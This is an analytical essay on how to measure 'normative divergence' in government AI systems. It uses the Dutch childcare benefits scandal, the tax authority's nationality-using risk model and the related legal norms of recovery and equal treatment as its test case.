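# Measuring normative divergence in public AI systems: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a test case

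## The childcare benefits scandal and the risk-scoring model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire) came to public attention in 2018. The benefits office (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen), the part of the tax authority that paid and checked childcare benefit, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums back, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Parents with a migrant background and parents on low incomes suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The office chose files for checking partly with a statistical model, which for years used the applicant's nationality as an input. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state was still handling victims' claims in 2026.

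Normative divergence is the degree to which a public AI system's observed behaviour and its consequences depart from formal standards, such as equal-treatment law, or from what the people affected find acceptable. There is a good deal of evidence for measuring it in the Dutch model, because parliament and regulators obtained the model's inputs, its dates of use and figures on the people it selected.

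### Advance payment and full recovery

Childcare benefit repays part of what parents spend on a registered childcare centre or childminder while they work or study. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, below the Human Rights Institute), which rules on discrimination complaints, described the procedure in its preliminary study of 2022, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. A parent applies with the hours of care, the hourly price and the expected income for the year, and the benefits office uses these to pay an advance. The parent has to report any changes. Once the tax authority has assessed the year's income, the office fixes the final award and settles the difference. Applicants bore the risk of errors. Because the advance is based on estimates, some parents will owe money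 back without having done anything wrong.

The law originally obliged the office to reclaim the full amount due, with no power to reduce it. That amount depended on how strictly officials read the conditions, and they read them very strictly. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 8 December 2021, describes how the office treated an entire application as unjustified when an official found that information was missing or that a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. The office then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it, or both. Full recovery, meaning the reclaiming of a whole year's benefit even when the error was small, lasted until October 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law.

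According to Amnesty, the benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones. In an invented example, a low-income family has a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year. It receives €11,520 in benefit and owes the childminder the remaining €480, but pays only €400 of that. One could argue that the care really cost €11,920, which would reduce the benefit to €11,443.20 and make the overpayment €76.80. Under full recovery, the office would reclaim all €11,520, which is 150 times as much. A high-income family with the same bill and the same €80 gap would have to repay only about €4,000, so poorer families faced larger debts because they had received more benefit.

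### From hard enforcement to the fall of the cabinet

The scheme dates from 2005. According to Amnesty, from 2011 the government adopted increasingly harsh and automated checks, with little room for individual circumstances, because it feared people were gaming the social security system. In 2013 the country was preoccupied with the "Bulgarian fraud", organised benefit fraud involving Bulgarian nationals. That same year the benefits office began to use the risk model and to take part in the CAF investigations, which were led by humans and targeted childcare agencies and the parents who used them. The tax authority also had to show that its new fraud work brought in enough money to cover its costs, which Amnesty calls a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible.

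Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, one of the four, published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Parliament did not appoint a committee of inquiry until July 2020. The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appeared that December, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

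The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation programme, gives the latest official count of victims. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The government told the Dutch Senate that it had paid out more than €1.7 billion in total by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

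The figure of 43,753 recognised parents depends on the test used to recognise them. About 14,740 of them failed a first, quick assessment and were recognised only after a full review. There are also doubts in the other direction. In July 2026, after a ruling by the Council of State and reports in the newspaper NRC, the state secretary acknowledged parliament's questions about possible overcompensation (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The figure is best read as the number of parents who passed a compensation test, and as a rough guide to how many were harmed.

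### How a file came up for review

Every application and every change went through automated checks, and some then went to an official for manual review. The Human Rights Institute classified the ways an application or change could end up in manual review, and the ministry's December 2021 letter mentions another, a watch list of named people.

| Route | What set off the check | When |
|---|---|---|
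| Risk model | A high score for the chance that the application was incorrect | Application and advance |
| High-benefit rule (HOTHOR, "high benefit, high risk") | An award above a set yearly amount | Before the office granted or changed the benefit |
| Other thematic searches | Simple queries that staff ran at intervals, for instance for recipients who had moved in with a partner | Advance and final award |
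| Continuous automatic rules | No income given, or two claims for the same child | Mostly during the advance |
| Checks on the final award | Figures that the system could not settle by itself, such as the hours of care actually used | Final award |
| Fraud investigations, including CAF | A tip, a signal from another public body, or irregularities that an official had noticed | After a signal |
| Watch list | An official had put the person on the list by hand | Every later application or change |

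CAF stood for a joint approach to "facilitators", the intermediaries whom the tax authority suspected of organising fraud. Unlike the other investigations, CAF investigations started with an agency, and the office could then decide to review the parents who bought care there, whatever their own files showed. According to the Human Rights Institute, the programme ended in 2018. Officials also selected people by nationality in other fraud work. Amnesty cites a case in which an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

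Officially, these routes were separate, and in December 2021 the ministry still told parliament that the CAF investigations had made no use of the risk model. It corrected this four months later. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), dated 21 April, reports that staff had added the model's score to the work of a "screening team", which assessed signals of abuse and helped to decide whether to open a CAF investigation. The team could pass the score on to the investigators. The high-benefit rule also used the model's prepared source data, but not its scores.

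### The intent label and the fraud blacklist

Once the office had reclaimed a benefit, all parents could repay it under a standard arrangement of 24 equal monthly instalments, which in the example above means €480 a month. Parents who could not manage that could ask for a personal arrangement based on ability to pay. The office then considered whether the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence" (opzet/grove schuld), and if it applied that label, it refused the personal arrangement. According to Amnesty, labelled parents could not pay in instalments at all. According to the Human Rights Institute and the ministry, they were excluded only from the personal arrangement, which was still enough to push people below subsistence level. The tax authority also refused in some cases to cooperate with a voluntary debt settlement for labelled parents, and some of these parents faced forced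 collection.

The ministry concedes that the office often gave the label on weak grounds, or too quickly when the debt exceeded a certain amount. Amnesty, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry, reports that the office gave the label by default to parents whom officials already regarded as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. An €80 gap puts the invented family over both limits.

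The fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), was a separate register in which the tax authority recorded fraud signals about people. At the benefits office, a fraud team employee reviewed incoming signals and entered some of them by hand. About half of the people in the register were also put on the watch list, after which each new application or change they made went to manual review, sometimes for years. The ministry could not explain why one person was put on the watch list and another was not. Selection by the risk model did not automatically lead to an FSV entry or the intent label, but the register did influence the model through the cases the office used to build it.

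### How the risk model worked

A classifier sorts cases into categories, here applications that are probably correct and applications that are probably not. It commonly computes a score *s* for each case and flags the cases that reach a cut-off *t* (*s* ≥ *t*) for attention. The scoring formula can come from a fixed rule set, where people write down the criteria and their weights, or from a learned model, where software estimates the weights from past cases. A learned model's weights may change whenever someone retrains it.

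The Dutch risk model was learned from data. The state secretary explained it to parliament on 26 November 2021, a month after Amnesty's report, in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), an earlier letter with the same title. Each month, just before the benefits office made its draft decisions formal and paid out, it ran the drafts for rent benefit and childcare benefit through the model, which scored the two benefits separately.

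The model's inputs, which the office called indicators, were facts about the application and the applicant. The office's staff and data specialists chose most of them in 2013, based on experience with incorrect applications, and kept the ones that showed a statistical link with errors. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* lists 42 indicators for the childcare model for the years 2014 to 2019. Some concern the care itself, such as the number of hours, the distance between home and childcare, and how long after the start of care the parent applied. Others concern the parent, such as age, income, whether they had a partner, house moves, welfare benefits, debts to the office, and unpaid health insurance premiums.

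To set the weights, the office supplied thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand, each marked "correct" or "incorrect". This outcome was the training label, the result the model had to learn to predict. It did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. The first examples came mainly from earlier manual checks. According to the December letter, some also came from the predecessor of FSV. Later the office added applications that the model had selected, applications from people on the watch list, and others that it had drawn at random.

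The software used these examples to work out thresholds and weights. If errors were more common among parents who lived more than, for example, 10 kilometres from the childcare address, a longer distance raised the score. Values that were common in incorrect applications and rare in correct ones counted heavily, and a low parental contribution was often such a value. Other values lowered the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained eight of the resulting scorecards, from March 2016 to April 2019. Each indicator on a scorecard has its own points, which add up to the risk score.

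The ministry argues that nobody can state how a single indicator affected the score over time. The software weighed the indicators in combination, so removing one would have shifted the weights of the others, and both the list of indicators and their weights kept changing. This argument is fair for the whole period, but less convincing for a single month with a surviving scorecard, which shows the points for each indicator.

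Scores ran from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored under 0.2. Accounts of the cut-off for manual review differ. According to the November letter, it depended on the available staff, and officials received as many of the highest-scoring files as they could handle that month. The Data Protection Authority recorded that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications, but also recorded the office's statement that it reviewed in principle everything above 0.8 and then added the next highest. The figure of 100 cannot have been typical. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the letter of April 2022, gives about 26,000 manual reviews of childcare benefit from 2014 through 2019, or roughly 370 for each month in which the model ran. In a typical year, these reviews covered under 1% of all recipients.

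A high score did not always lead to a check. The office left out applications in which nothing had changed, files it had recently checked, and files with a pending objection. Officials who received the remaining files saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared each application with the legal conditions and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

An official, not the model, always made the decision on the benefit. Selection still affected parents, because the office withheld the payment until the official decided. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Parents who already had a benefit kept receiving the old amount but did not get the increase they had requested. If the documents did not arrive, or the office did not file them properly, it wrongly corrected the benefit under the strict rules that allowed it to recover the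 full amount.

### When it ran, and what to call it

Sources give different end dates because the model stopped in stages. It ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019. Eerste Kamer (2024), a study sent to the Senate in December 2024, repeats these dates. The office then stopped running the model because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. Management formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law. According to the ministry's analysis, the office still used the results of the last run until mid-July 2020 to help select addresses for joint inspection projects and in its own enquiries into a terrorism-financing case.

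In October 2021, Amnesty described the model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without programmers telling it to, and classed its use of nationality as racial profiling. This description has shaped how people outside the Netherlands think of the model. "Self-learning" is accurate for the weights, and "black box" fits the position of the reviewing official. But analysts and enforcement staff, not the model, proposed the indicators and withdrew those that had stopped being useful. Amnesty itself presupposed such human choices when it criticised the designers' assumptions. Officials supplied nationality as an input but did not write a rule penalising foreigners. Past cases determined how much nationality counted.

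Amnesty and the government also disagreed about the model's purpose. The benefits office described it as supervision and error prevention, while Amnesty described it as fraud detection. The Senate study partly supports Amnesty, since it notes that the model appeared in 2013 among the measures against systematic benefit fraud. The model itself predicted whether an application was incorrect, whatever the cause.

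### The years in which nationality counted

Nationality was an input to the childcare model from 2014 until October 2018. The published list marks it as an input in five of the six years from 2014 to 2019, and the November 2021 letter reports that the office removed it in October 2018. The list does not cover 2013, but according to the letter, the indicator was part of the model's original design that year because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The rent benefit model used nationality until April 2019. In a further annex, the Ministerie van Financiën counted 71 runs of the childcare model that used nationality, against 92 for the most frequently used indicators.

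The indicator was "yes" for anyone with Dutch nationality, including people with a second nationality, and "no" for everyone else. A "no" raised the risk score. According to the ministry, this effect shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, until the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. The office dropped it for that reason. The Data Protection Authority did not publish its finding that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory until July 2020.

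Besides nationality, the list contains the "age" of the applicant's citizen service number, which everyone in the Dutch population register has. According to the office's own data protection assessment, this was used to establish how long someone had been in the Netherlands. That makes it a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. The median age of the number was 2 years among parents whom the model selected, against 28 years among all recipients. The ministry pointed out the link with nationality to parliament only in April 2022.

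The ministry's analysis also found that 21% of the selected parents did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. Only 23% of the selected parents had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients, and applicants' average yearly income was €14,948, compared with €38,485. An instalment of €480 takes more than a third of the monthly income of someone earning €14,948 a year. The ministry points out that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and so run the greatest risk of a large repayment, which in its view explains part of the pattern. In the November letter, the ministry did not rule out bias.

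### Victims whom the model did not select

The model selected only some of the parents harmed in the affair. The ministry's total of 79,000 people whom officials reviewed after selection by the model includes rent benefit, which accounted for most of the reviews. About 26,000 reviews concerned childcare benefit. Even if each of these had concerned a different parent, and the state had later recognised all those parents as victims, the model would not have selected more than 17,000 of the 43,753 recognised victims. Records for 2013 are missing. At the average pace of the later years, the model's first nine months would have added some 3,300 reviews, which would reduce the number of victims it did not select to just over 14,000. The true number is probably higher, because some parents went through more than one review and not every review ended in harm.

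Officials identified these parents in other ways, including through the CAF investigations, in which they picked an agency and then investigated its customers. Amnesty called the risk model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not attribute all the harm to it. The model may still have played a part in the remaining cases, because its scores went to the screening team and, in some cases, from there to CAF investigators. In April 2022 the ministry ordered an external investigation into how widely officials had used the scores and how this had affected the people concerned.

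## What normative divergence means

The term "normative divergence" comes from Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, a conceptual paper whose final version appeared in *Government Information Quarterly* in November 2023. The paper tried to join the separate vocabularies that political scientists and computer scientists were using to write about government AI. Straub and colleagues selected 99 influential articles, extracted 69 terms from them, such as "transparency" and "harm", and mapped which terms occurred together. They proposed three dimensions for describing any government system that contains an AI application: operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence.

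The paper defines normative divergence as the degree to which a public AI system's observed behaviour in its current environment, including the consequences of that behaviour, departs from formal institutional standards and from "affected parties' perceptions of acceptable behaviour". In several places it calls this dimension "normative salience", which is a slightly different idea. Autonomous weapons, for example, are salient because they raise moral concern before anyone has seen one at work, but divergence requires a norm and an observed departure from it.

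### The parts of the definition

The definition applies to a whole government system, which for Straub and colleagues includes the people who operate it and the institution around it. In the Dutch case, that would include the risk model, the official who reviewed the file and the hold on the parent's payment during the review. Straub and colleagues do not say where such a system ends, which makes a large difference to how the definition applies.

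"Observed behaviour" is what the system did in actual cases, regardless of what its designers intended. The high share of people without Dutch nationality among the parents the model selected therefore matters more than the benefits office's description of the model as error prevention. A workable reading also has to count inputs, because the law can forbid an input regardless of its effect, even though the use of nationality as an input is strictly part of the model's design rather than its behaviour.

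The "current environment" matters because the same output can affect people very differently at different times. After full recovery ended in October 2019, for example, the same score exposed a parent to a much smaller debt. For a model that stopped running years ago, the "current environment" has to mean the environment at the time it ran. Straub and colleagues add that divergence can often be determined only locally, since norms and values vary between administrative regions.

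*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the harm that outlasts failed AI systems, lists debt, bankruptcy and more than 1,600 removals of children from their homes as consequences of the Dutch scandal. Its account relies on Amnesty, and it gives dual nationality as a risk factor, although the ministry's indicator treated people with a second nationality as Dutch. The list is a fair illustration of what "consequences" might include, but weak evidence of how many of these events resulted from the model's selections.

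Straub and colleagues do not specify what counts as a formal institutional standard. Their examples of instruments for this dimension include New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment tool and an international standard on the governance of AI in organisations, but no equality statute. A Dutch benefits office is bound by equal-treatment law, data protection law and benefits legislation, and these may conflict with one another.

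The affected parties include citizens, the designers and engineers who build the system, and the managers and front-line officials who run it. Officials are worth asking because they may know things about the system that no parent could know. A drawback is that their approval then counts as evidence that the system is acceptable.

### Low, moderate and high

Straub and colleagues divide normative divergence into three levels. Divergence is low when the system's behaviour consistently matches both codified standards and affected parties' perceptions. It is moderate when the behaviour consistently matches codified standards but perceptions vary, and high when the behaviour consistently departs from codified standards. When divergence is high, they suggest reconsidering the system's operational fitness or epistemic alignment.

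They offer no rule for combining the two halves of the definition beyond these descriptions. Applying the descriptions to every combination gives the following result.

| Behaviour measured against codified standards | Everyone accepts it | People disagree | Everyone rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently complies | Low | Moderate | Moderate at most |
| Complies in some cases only | No level | No level | No level |
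| Consistently departs | High | High | High |

Most real systems probably belong in the middle row. The risk model used nationality until October 2018 and then stopped, so it complied with a ban on that input for only part of its life.

The top right-hand cell is more troubling. A system would count as moderate if it followed the law to the letter but every affected person rejected it. It might not reach even that level, because the moderate level describes variation in people's views and unanimous rejection involves none. Full recovery is close to a real example. Measured against benefits law as the highest administrative court read it at the time, the practice would have scored no worse than moderate while it was ruining people.

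Letting the law dominate has some merit. People sometimes reject a lawful system for bad reasons, such as its equal treatment of an unpopular minority, and an agency should not get a worse mark for that. But the scale gives this agency the same mark as the agency that demands €11,520 because €80 went unpaid, so the scale is of little use to anyone who has to decide what to change.

The paper also uses "high" divergence in two senses. In the written description of the levels, it depends on codified standards alone. In a diagram that places types of system along the three dimensions, the example of high divergence is complex lethal autonomous weapons, labelled "highly contested systems". Whether people contest a weapon depends on their perceptions, and a contested weapon that met every codified standard would be moderate by the written description. The wording of that description also changes,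 from behaviour that "consistently" diverges to divergence that "remains universal". "Consistently" suggests most of the system's decisions, while "universal" could mean every standard or every affected party.

Measuring normative divergence also depends on whose perceptions count, and how much. Suppose a system affects 100 parents, ten officials and five developers, and that 80 of the parents find it unacceptable while all the officials and developers approve. If each person has equal weight, 70% reject it (80 of 115). If each of the three groups has equal weight, the figure is 27%. Straub and colleagues do not choose between these methods, and their definition does not imply either one.

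They call this "arguably the hardest dimension to standardize", because norms and perceptions can change quickly and depend heavily on context, and they note that standards for it are especially scarce. They also accept that it may be impossible to measure in some contexts, since attributes such as accountability may make sense only for the human operators, not the machine. The three levels are best taken as a first sketch, which is roughly how they present them.

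### How it differs from related concepts

Operational fitness covers how far a system meets codified standards for its construction and functioning, and whether it can be expected to do a task better than the alternatives. The Dutch office made a judgement about fitness when it dropped nationality as an indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. The Data Protection Authority's finding that the same indicator was unlawful did not depend on how well it predicted errors. However, Straub and colleagues list an international technical report on bias in AI systems under operational fitness, so on their scheme the same test could bear on both dimensions.

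Epistemic alignment concerns how far information about the system meets standards for sharing it, and how well the affected parties know what the system does. A system can do well on this and still diverge badly. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months in a row. Anyone can read and understand the rule, yet it may discriminate against women on maternity leave. The two dimensions still affect each other, because people cannot object to something they have never heard of. The Dutch officials reviewed files without knowing why the model had picked them, so they could hardly have judged the selection rule.

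Statistical bias is a narrower idea than normative divergence, and a system can have one without the other. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, so the same algorithm can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

Suppose that 10% of benefit applications from people without Dutch nationality contain an error, compared with 5% of those from Dutch nationals. A model that uses nationality and predicts exactly 10% and 5% has no statistical bias. A second model that cannot use nationality and has no other information will predict the overall average for everyone, which is 5.2% if 4% of applicants lack Dutch nationality. That is 4.8 percentage points too low for the smaller group and 0.2 points too high for the larger one. The second model is statistically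 biased, but it complies with a ban on using nationality, which the first model violates. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two kinds of bias.

An auditor can, however, choose a statistic that is close to a legal norm. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a simple set of rules to identify students who might be receiving a grant they were not entitled to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested whether students with a non-European migration background were as likely to be classified as "high risk" as students with a Dutch or European one. The paper justifies this measure by its fit with European law on indirect discrimination, which concerns adverse effects on a group. A difference between the two probabilities is evidence of such an effect, but it is a breach only if the agency has no objective justification.

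Legal non-compliance covers part of the first half of the definition, but it is usually a matter of yes or no, whereas divergence comes in degrees. If the effect of nationality on the risk score shrank over the years, as the ministry maintains, nationality had less and less influence on whom the model selected, but using it remained just as unlawful. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reports that the Data Protection Authority reasoned that the indicator could lead to higher scores for applicants who were not Dutch citizens. That argument does not depend on the size of the effect, but assessing how badly the system treated people requires measuring it.

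Finally, AI misalignment is about intentions or goals. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a wider definition that also covers conflict with the intentions of specific communities or of society as a whole. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

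If the benefits office wanted a list of applications that were likely to be incorrect, the risk model was directly aligned, but it could still diverge from the law and from what parents found acceptable. If the office wanted to catch fraud, as Amnesty argues, the model was not directly aligned, because its training label did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Conversely, a bug that made the software pick files at random would defeat the office's purpose without singling out any group. Social alignment is closer to normative divergence, but Korinek and Balwit base it on people's welfare, and people do not always find what is good for them acceptable.

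### A profile instead of a score

Most of these problems come from squeezing different gaps into one word. The definition itself does not require this. One can rebuild it, going beyond what Straub and colleagues propose, as a profile with a separate entry for each norm, stage of the process, group of people and date:

gap (norm, stage, group, date) = what was observed − what the norm allows

A ban on using nationality allows zero use. At the scoring stage, the gap for applicants without Dutch nationality is therefore 1 in September 2018 and 0 in November 2018, after the office had removed the indicator. Another entry could measure unequal selection: if a hypothetical norm allowed a difference of one percentage point between two groups, and the system selected 3% of one and 0.8% of the other, the gap would be 1.2 points. This gap could persist after November 2018 because other inputs may carry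 some of the same information as nationality. For perceptions, the observed figure might be the share of parents who find a practice unacceptable. No law sets a maximum for that share, so the auditor has to choose one and defend it.

Separating the stages helps to locate the fault. Danks and London trace algorithmic bias to several sources, including unsuitable training data, the use of information that should be left out, and the use of an algorithm outside the setting it was meant for. The screening team did the last of these when it used the risk score to assess signals of abuse. The score may have been a defensible guide to incorrect applications but a misleading one to abuse, and an average over both uses would hide that difference.

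*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also rates dimensions separately, grading AI governance arrangements as "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on legitimacy, accountability and other dimensions. It ties each grade to conditions that a reader can check. Accountability is failing, for instance, if no information reaches outsiders, no competent body exists to judge the conduct, or there are no consequences. The three levels of normative divergence would be more useful with conditions as definite as these.

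A profile has its own drawbacks. Five norms, four stages, three groups and six years already make 360 entries. If each were a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 18 would show a gap by chance in a system that had none. An auditor could also report only the worst entries, or only the best. The remedy is to name the norms and groups beforehand and publish every entry, including the empty and unfavourable ones. Someone still has to decide whether a large gap for 50 people is worse than a small one for 50,000, but the profile makes that decision harder to hide.

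### What the Dutch case has to supply

The Dutch case has to meet five conditions to show how normative divergence can be measured. Researchers must be able to specify the norms, observe the behaviour, compute the gap between them, attribute that gap to the system, and apply the method to other systems. Failure to meet any condition undermines the entries it affects, though other entries may still hold.

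Norms are easiest to specify when a rule forbids something outright, as with nationality. Fairness in general is harder to specify. Straub and colleagues, following earlier legal work, regard it as something that affected parties keep negotiating "rather than fixed or automatable". *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". If that is right, an auditor can state some norms exactly and others only as a range of defensible readings.

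Observation depends on what officials recorded and kept. The Dutch files cover inputs and selections unusually well, despite some gaps, but cover perceptions much less well. Parents who did not know in 2015 that a model existed could not have had an opinion of it, and a survey held now would record what they think in hindsight.

Computing a gap requires an observed figure and a permitted figure in the same unit. An outright ban makes this possible because the permitted number of violations is zero. The prohibition of indirect discrimination sets no number, because the acceptable difference depends on the reasons for it. In that case, the data can show at most the size of the difference, and a court or regulator has to decide whether the reasons justify it.

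How much harm an audit attributes to a system depends on where it draws the system's boundary, so it has to state that boundary before it reports a number. If "the system" is the entire benefits office, nearly all the harm is included, but the audit no longer measures a classifier. If it is only the risk model, much of the harm is excluded, because the model cannot have selected most of the recognised victims, and full recovery of benefits was a matter of law and official practice. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* analyses the model but stresses that the scandal involved the tax authority's complete working procedure.

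Of these conditions, researchers are most likely to take for granted that the method carries over to other systems. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in the public sector and found that 41% contained at least one conclusion broader than the systems studied could support. They propose sorting systems into five types: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models that experts can inspect, "black-box" models that they cannot, general-purpose systems such as large language models, and agents that act over time. They also write that a black-box model likely caused the Dutch scandal. It is doubtful both that the model was a black box and that it caused the scandal. The surviving scorecards list the points for each indicator, as one would expect of a glass-box model, and officials found many of the victims without the model.

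Auditors can compare selection rates without access to a model's internals, so the method should work for any system that flags people for a check. The DUO audit, for example, applied it to plain rules. But an agent that writes to applicants, requests documents and updates their records over several weeks may never make a selection that an auditor could count.

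## Which legal norms the system should be measured against

To measure how far a system departed from the law, an auditor has to know what the law required. In the Dutch case, that depended on the norm and the date. Until October 2019, the benefits office and the highest administrative court read benefits law as requiring full recovery. Data protection law, equal-treatment law and the general principle of proportionality meanwhile limited how officials could treat parents, so the office could comply with one norm and breach another in the same case.

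### Full recovery and the rulings of October 2019

Article 26 of the act that governs income-related benefits set the rule on recovery. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) quotes it in English: if a revision of a benefit resulted in an amount to be recovered, the person concerned "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This wording does not specify that amount, so the parent in the earlier example, who left €80 unpaid, could have owed €76.80 or the whole €11,520. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, called the office's strict reading the "all or nothing approach".

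The legislature had made the strict reading easier. According to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), the government left out a hardship clause, although Dutch social security laws generally have one. In its advice on the bill, the Council of State had said such a clause was crucial to prevent "grave injustices". Yet its Administrative Jurisdiction Division, the highest court for disputes about benefits, interpreted the act strictly for years and consistently overruled lower courts that chose a milder reading.

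On 23 October 2019, the Division reversed its position in two judgments, although the text of the benefits act had not changed. It now held that the act gave the office discretion over the amount to reclaim. It also held that the office had to make sure the harm to the parent was proportionate to the purpose of the decision, as required by Article 3:4 of the general act on administrative law. The legislature has since written a power to moderate recovery into Article 26 of the benefits act.

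### Conduct that the courts upheld

It is disputable whether full recovery diverged from the law before that date. The argument that it did not is that, where a country has a highest court, the law at a given moment is, for practical purposes, what that court will uphold. The case law treated full recovery as something the act required, not merely allowed. An official who reduced a recovery in 2016 would have acted against that case law, and an auditor who reported a breach that year would have had to rely on a reading that the highest court had rejected. Officials and citizens also need to be able to rely on settled case law.

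The opposite argument is that the text of the act did not change, so if it left room for proportionality on 23 October 2019, it left the same room the day before, and the court had been wrong. Legal scholars disagree. Some of those Bouwmeester cites call the legislation "draconic", while others maintain that it had always allowed the office and the courts to take individual circumstances into account.

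Smuha argues more broadly that proportionality is part of legality itself, so authorities must weigh a decision's effects on the individual against its purpose. An authority that applies a rule mechanically, without this weighing, practises legalism rather than legality. The Council of State later accepted much of the criticism. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had long failed to recognise the systemic failures at the tax authority, and that parents had not received the protection they should expect from the highest administrative court.

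The law as the courts applied it in 2016 is the fairer standard for judging an individual official or what an auditor could have reported at the time. The courts' later reading is better for measuring harm. An audit that used only the earlier standard would count full recovery as compliant through 22 October 2019 and as a violation from the next day, even though a parent's debt was just as ruinous on both days.

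The profile of gaps therefore needs two dates for each legal entry, one for the behaviour and one for the reading of the law. For the parent with the €80 gap, a full recovery in 2016 has a gap of zero under the 2016 reading. If the office may reclaim only the real overpayment, the gap is €11,443.20. That second figure is not certain, because the 2019 rulings gave the office discretion rather than a formula. An auditor would have to report a range and explain the assumption behind each end.

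The courts had also approved only part of how the office worked. They upheld its strict recovery policy, which is separate from how officials chose which parents to check.

The parliamentary inquiry applied a wider standard. Its December 2020 report concluded that "fundamental principles of the rule of law have been violated". The committee blamed the legislature, meaning parliament and the government together, for passing laws that were "tough as nails" and could not do justice to individual circumstances. Bouwmeester also cites the committee among the critics of the judiciary. Its finding was not a court judgment, though, and is hard to turn into an entry for a risk model, since no input or selection rate would show that a model complied with the rule of law. The finding is more useful as a warning about the other entries. An auditor should not simply report compliance when a practice complies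 with settled case law but an inquiry still concludes that the state violated basic principles.

### The equal-treatment test

Equal-treatment law offers a more definite procedure. The Human Rights Institute divides it into three steps and illustrates them with a 2016 ruling. In that case, four men of Somali and Ethiopian descent, all on social assistance, complained that their municipality had investigated them for fraud because of their origin.

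The Institute first considers the scope of the General Equal Treatment Act, which covers roughly work, access to goods and services, and social protection, and lists the characteristics it protects. Childcare benefit falls under social protection, where the Institute can test only for discrimination by race. It cannot test there for discrimination by nationality, which the act prohibits in other fields. "Race" has a broad legal meaning that includes skin colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin.

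The next step is to establish a difference in treatment. Direct discrimination means treating a person differently from another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, for instance rejecting a job applicant because she is pregnant. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice particularly affects people with such a characteristic. For example, an Italian rule that firefighters had to be at least 1.65 metres tall excluded mostly women. In Bulgaria, a state company hung electricity meters on high poles in certain districts where most residents were Roma. A complainant does not have to show intent to discriminate.

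The rules on evidence also favour the complainant, who only has to present facts that discrimination could reasonably explain. Discrimination need not be the only explanation, or even the most logical one. The burden of proof then shifts to the organisation. For example, an employer that did not renew a pregnant employee's contract can meet this burden by showing that it made the decision before she announced the pregnancy.

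In the 2016 case, the Institute found that descent had played no part in the investigation of three of the men. In the fourth man's file, an official had written that some Somalis in the Netherlands were known to claim benefits while living in England, and had given this as one reason to ask the British authorities about him. The Institute considered this passage enough to establish a presumption of direct discrimination.

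Direct discrimination is lawful only under a statutory exception. For instance, an employer may prefer an equally suitable applicant with a migration background in order to remove an existing disadvantage, if the preference is proportionate. No exception covered the investigation, so the municipality had discriminated against the fourth man. For indirect discrimination, an organisation can also offer an objective justification. It has to show that its practice served a legitimate aim, was suitable and necessary for that aim, and did not disproportionately harm the people affected.

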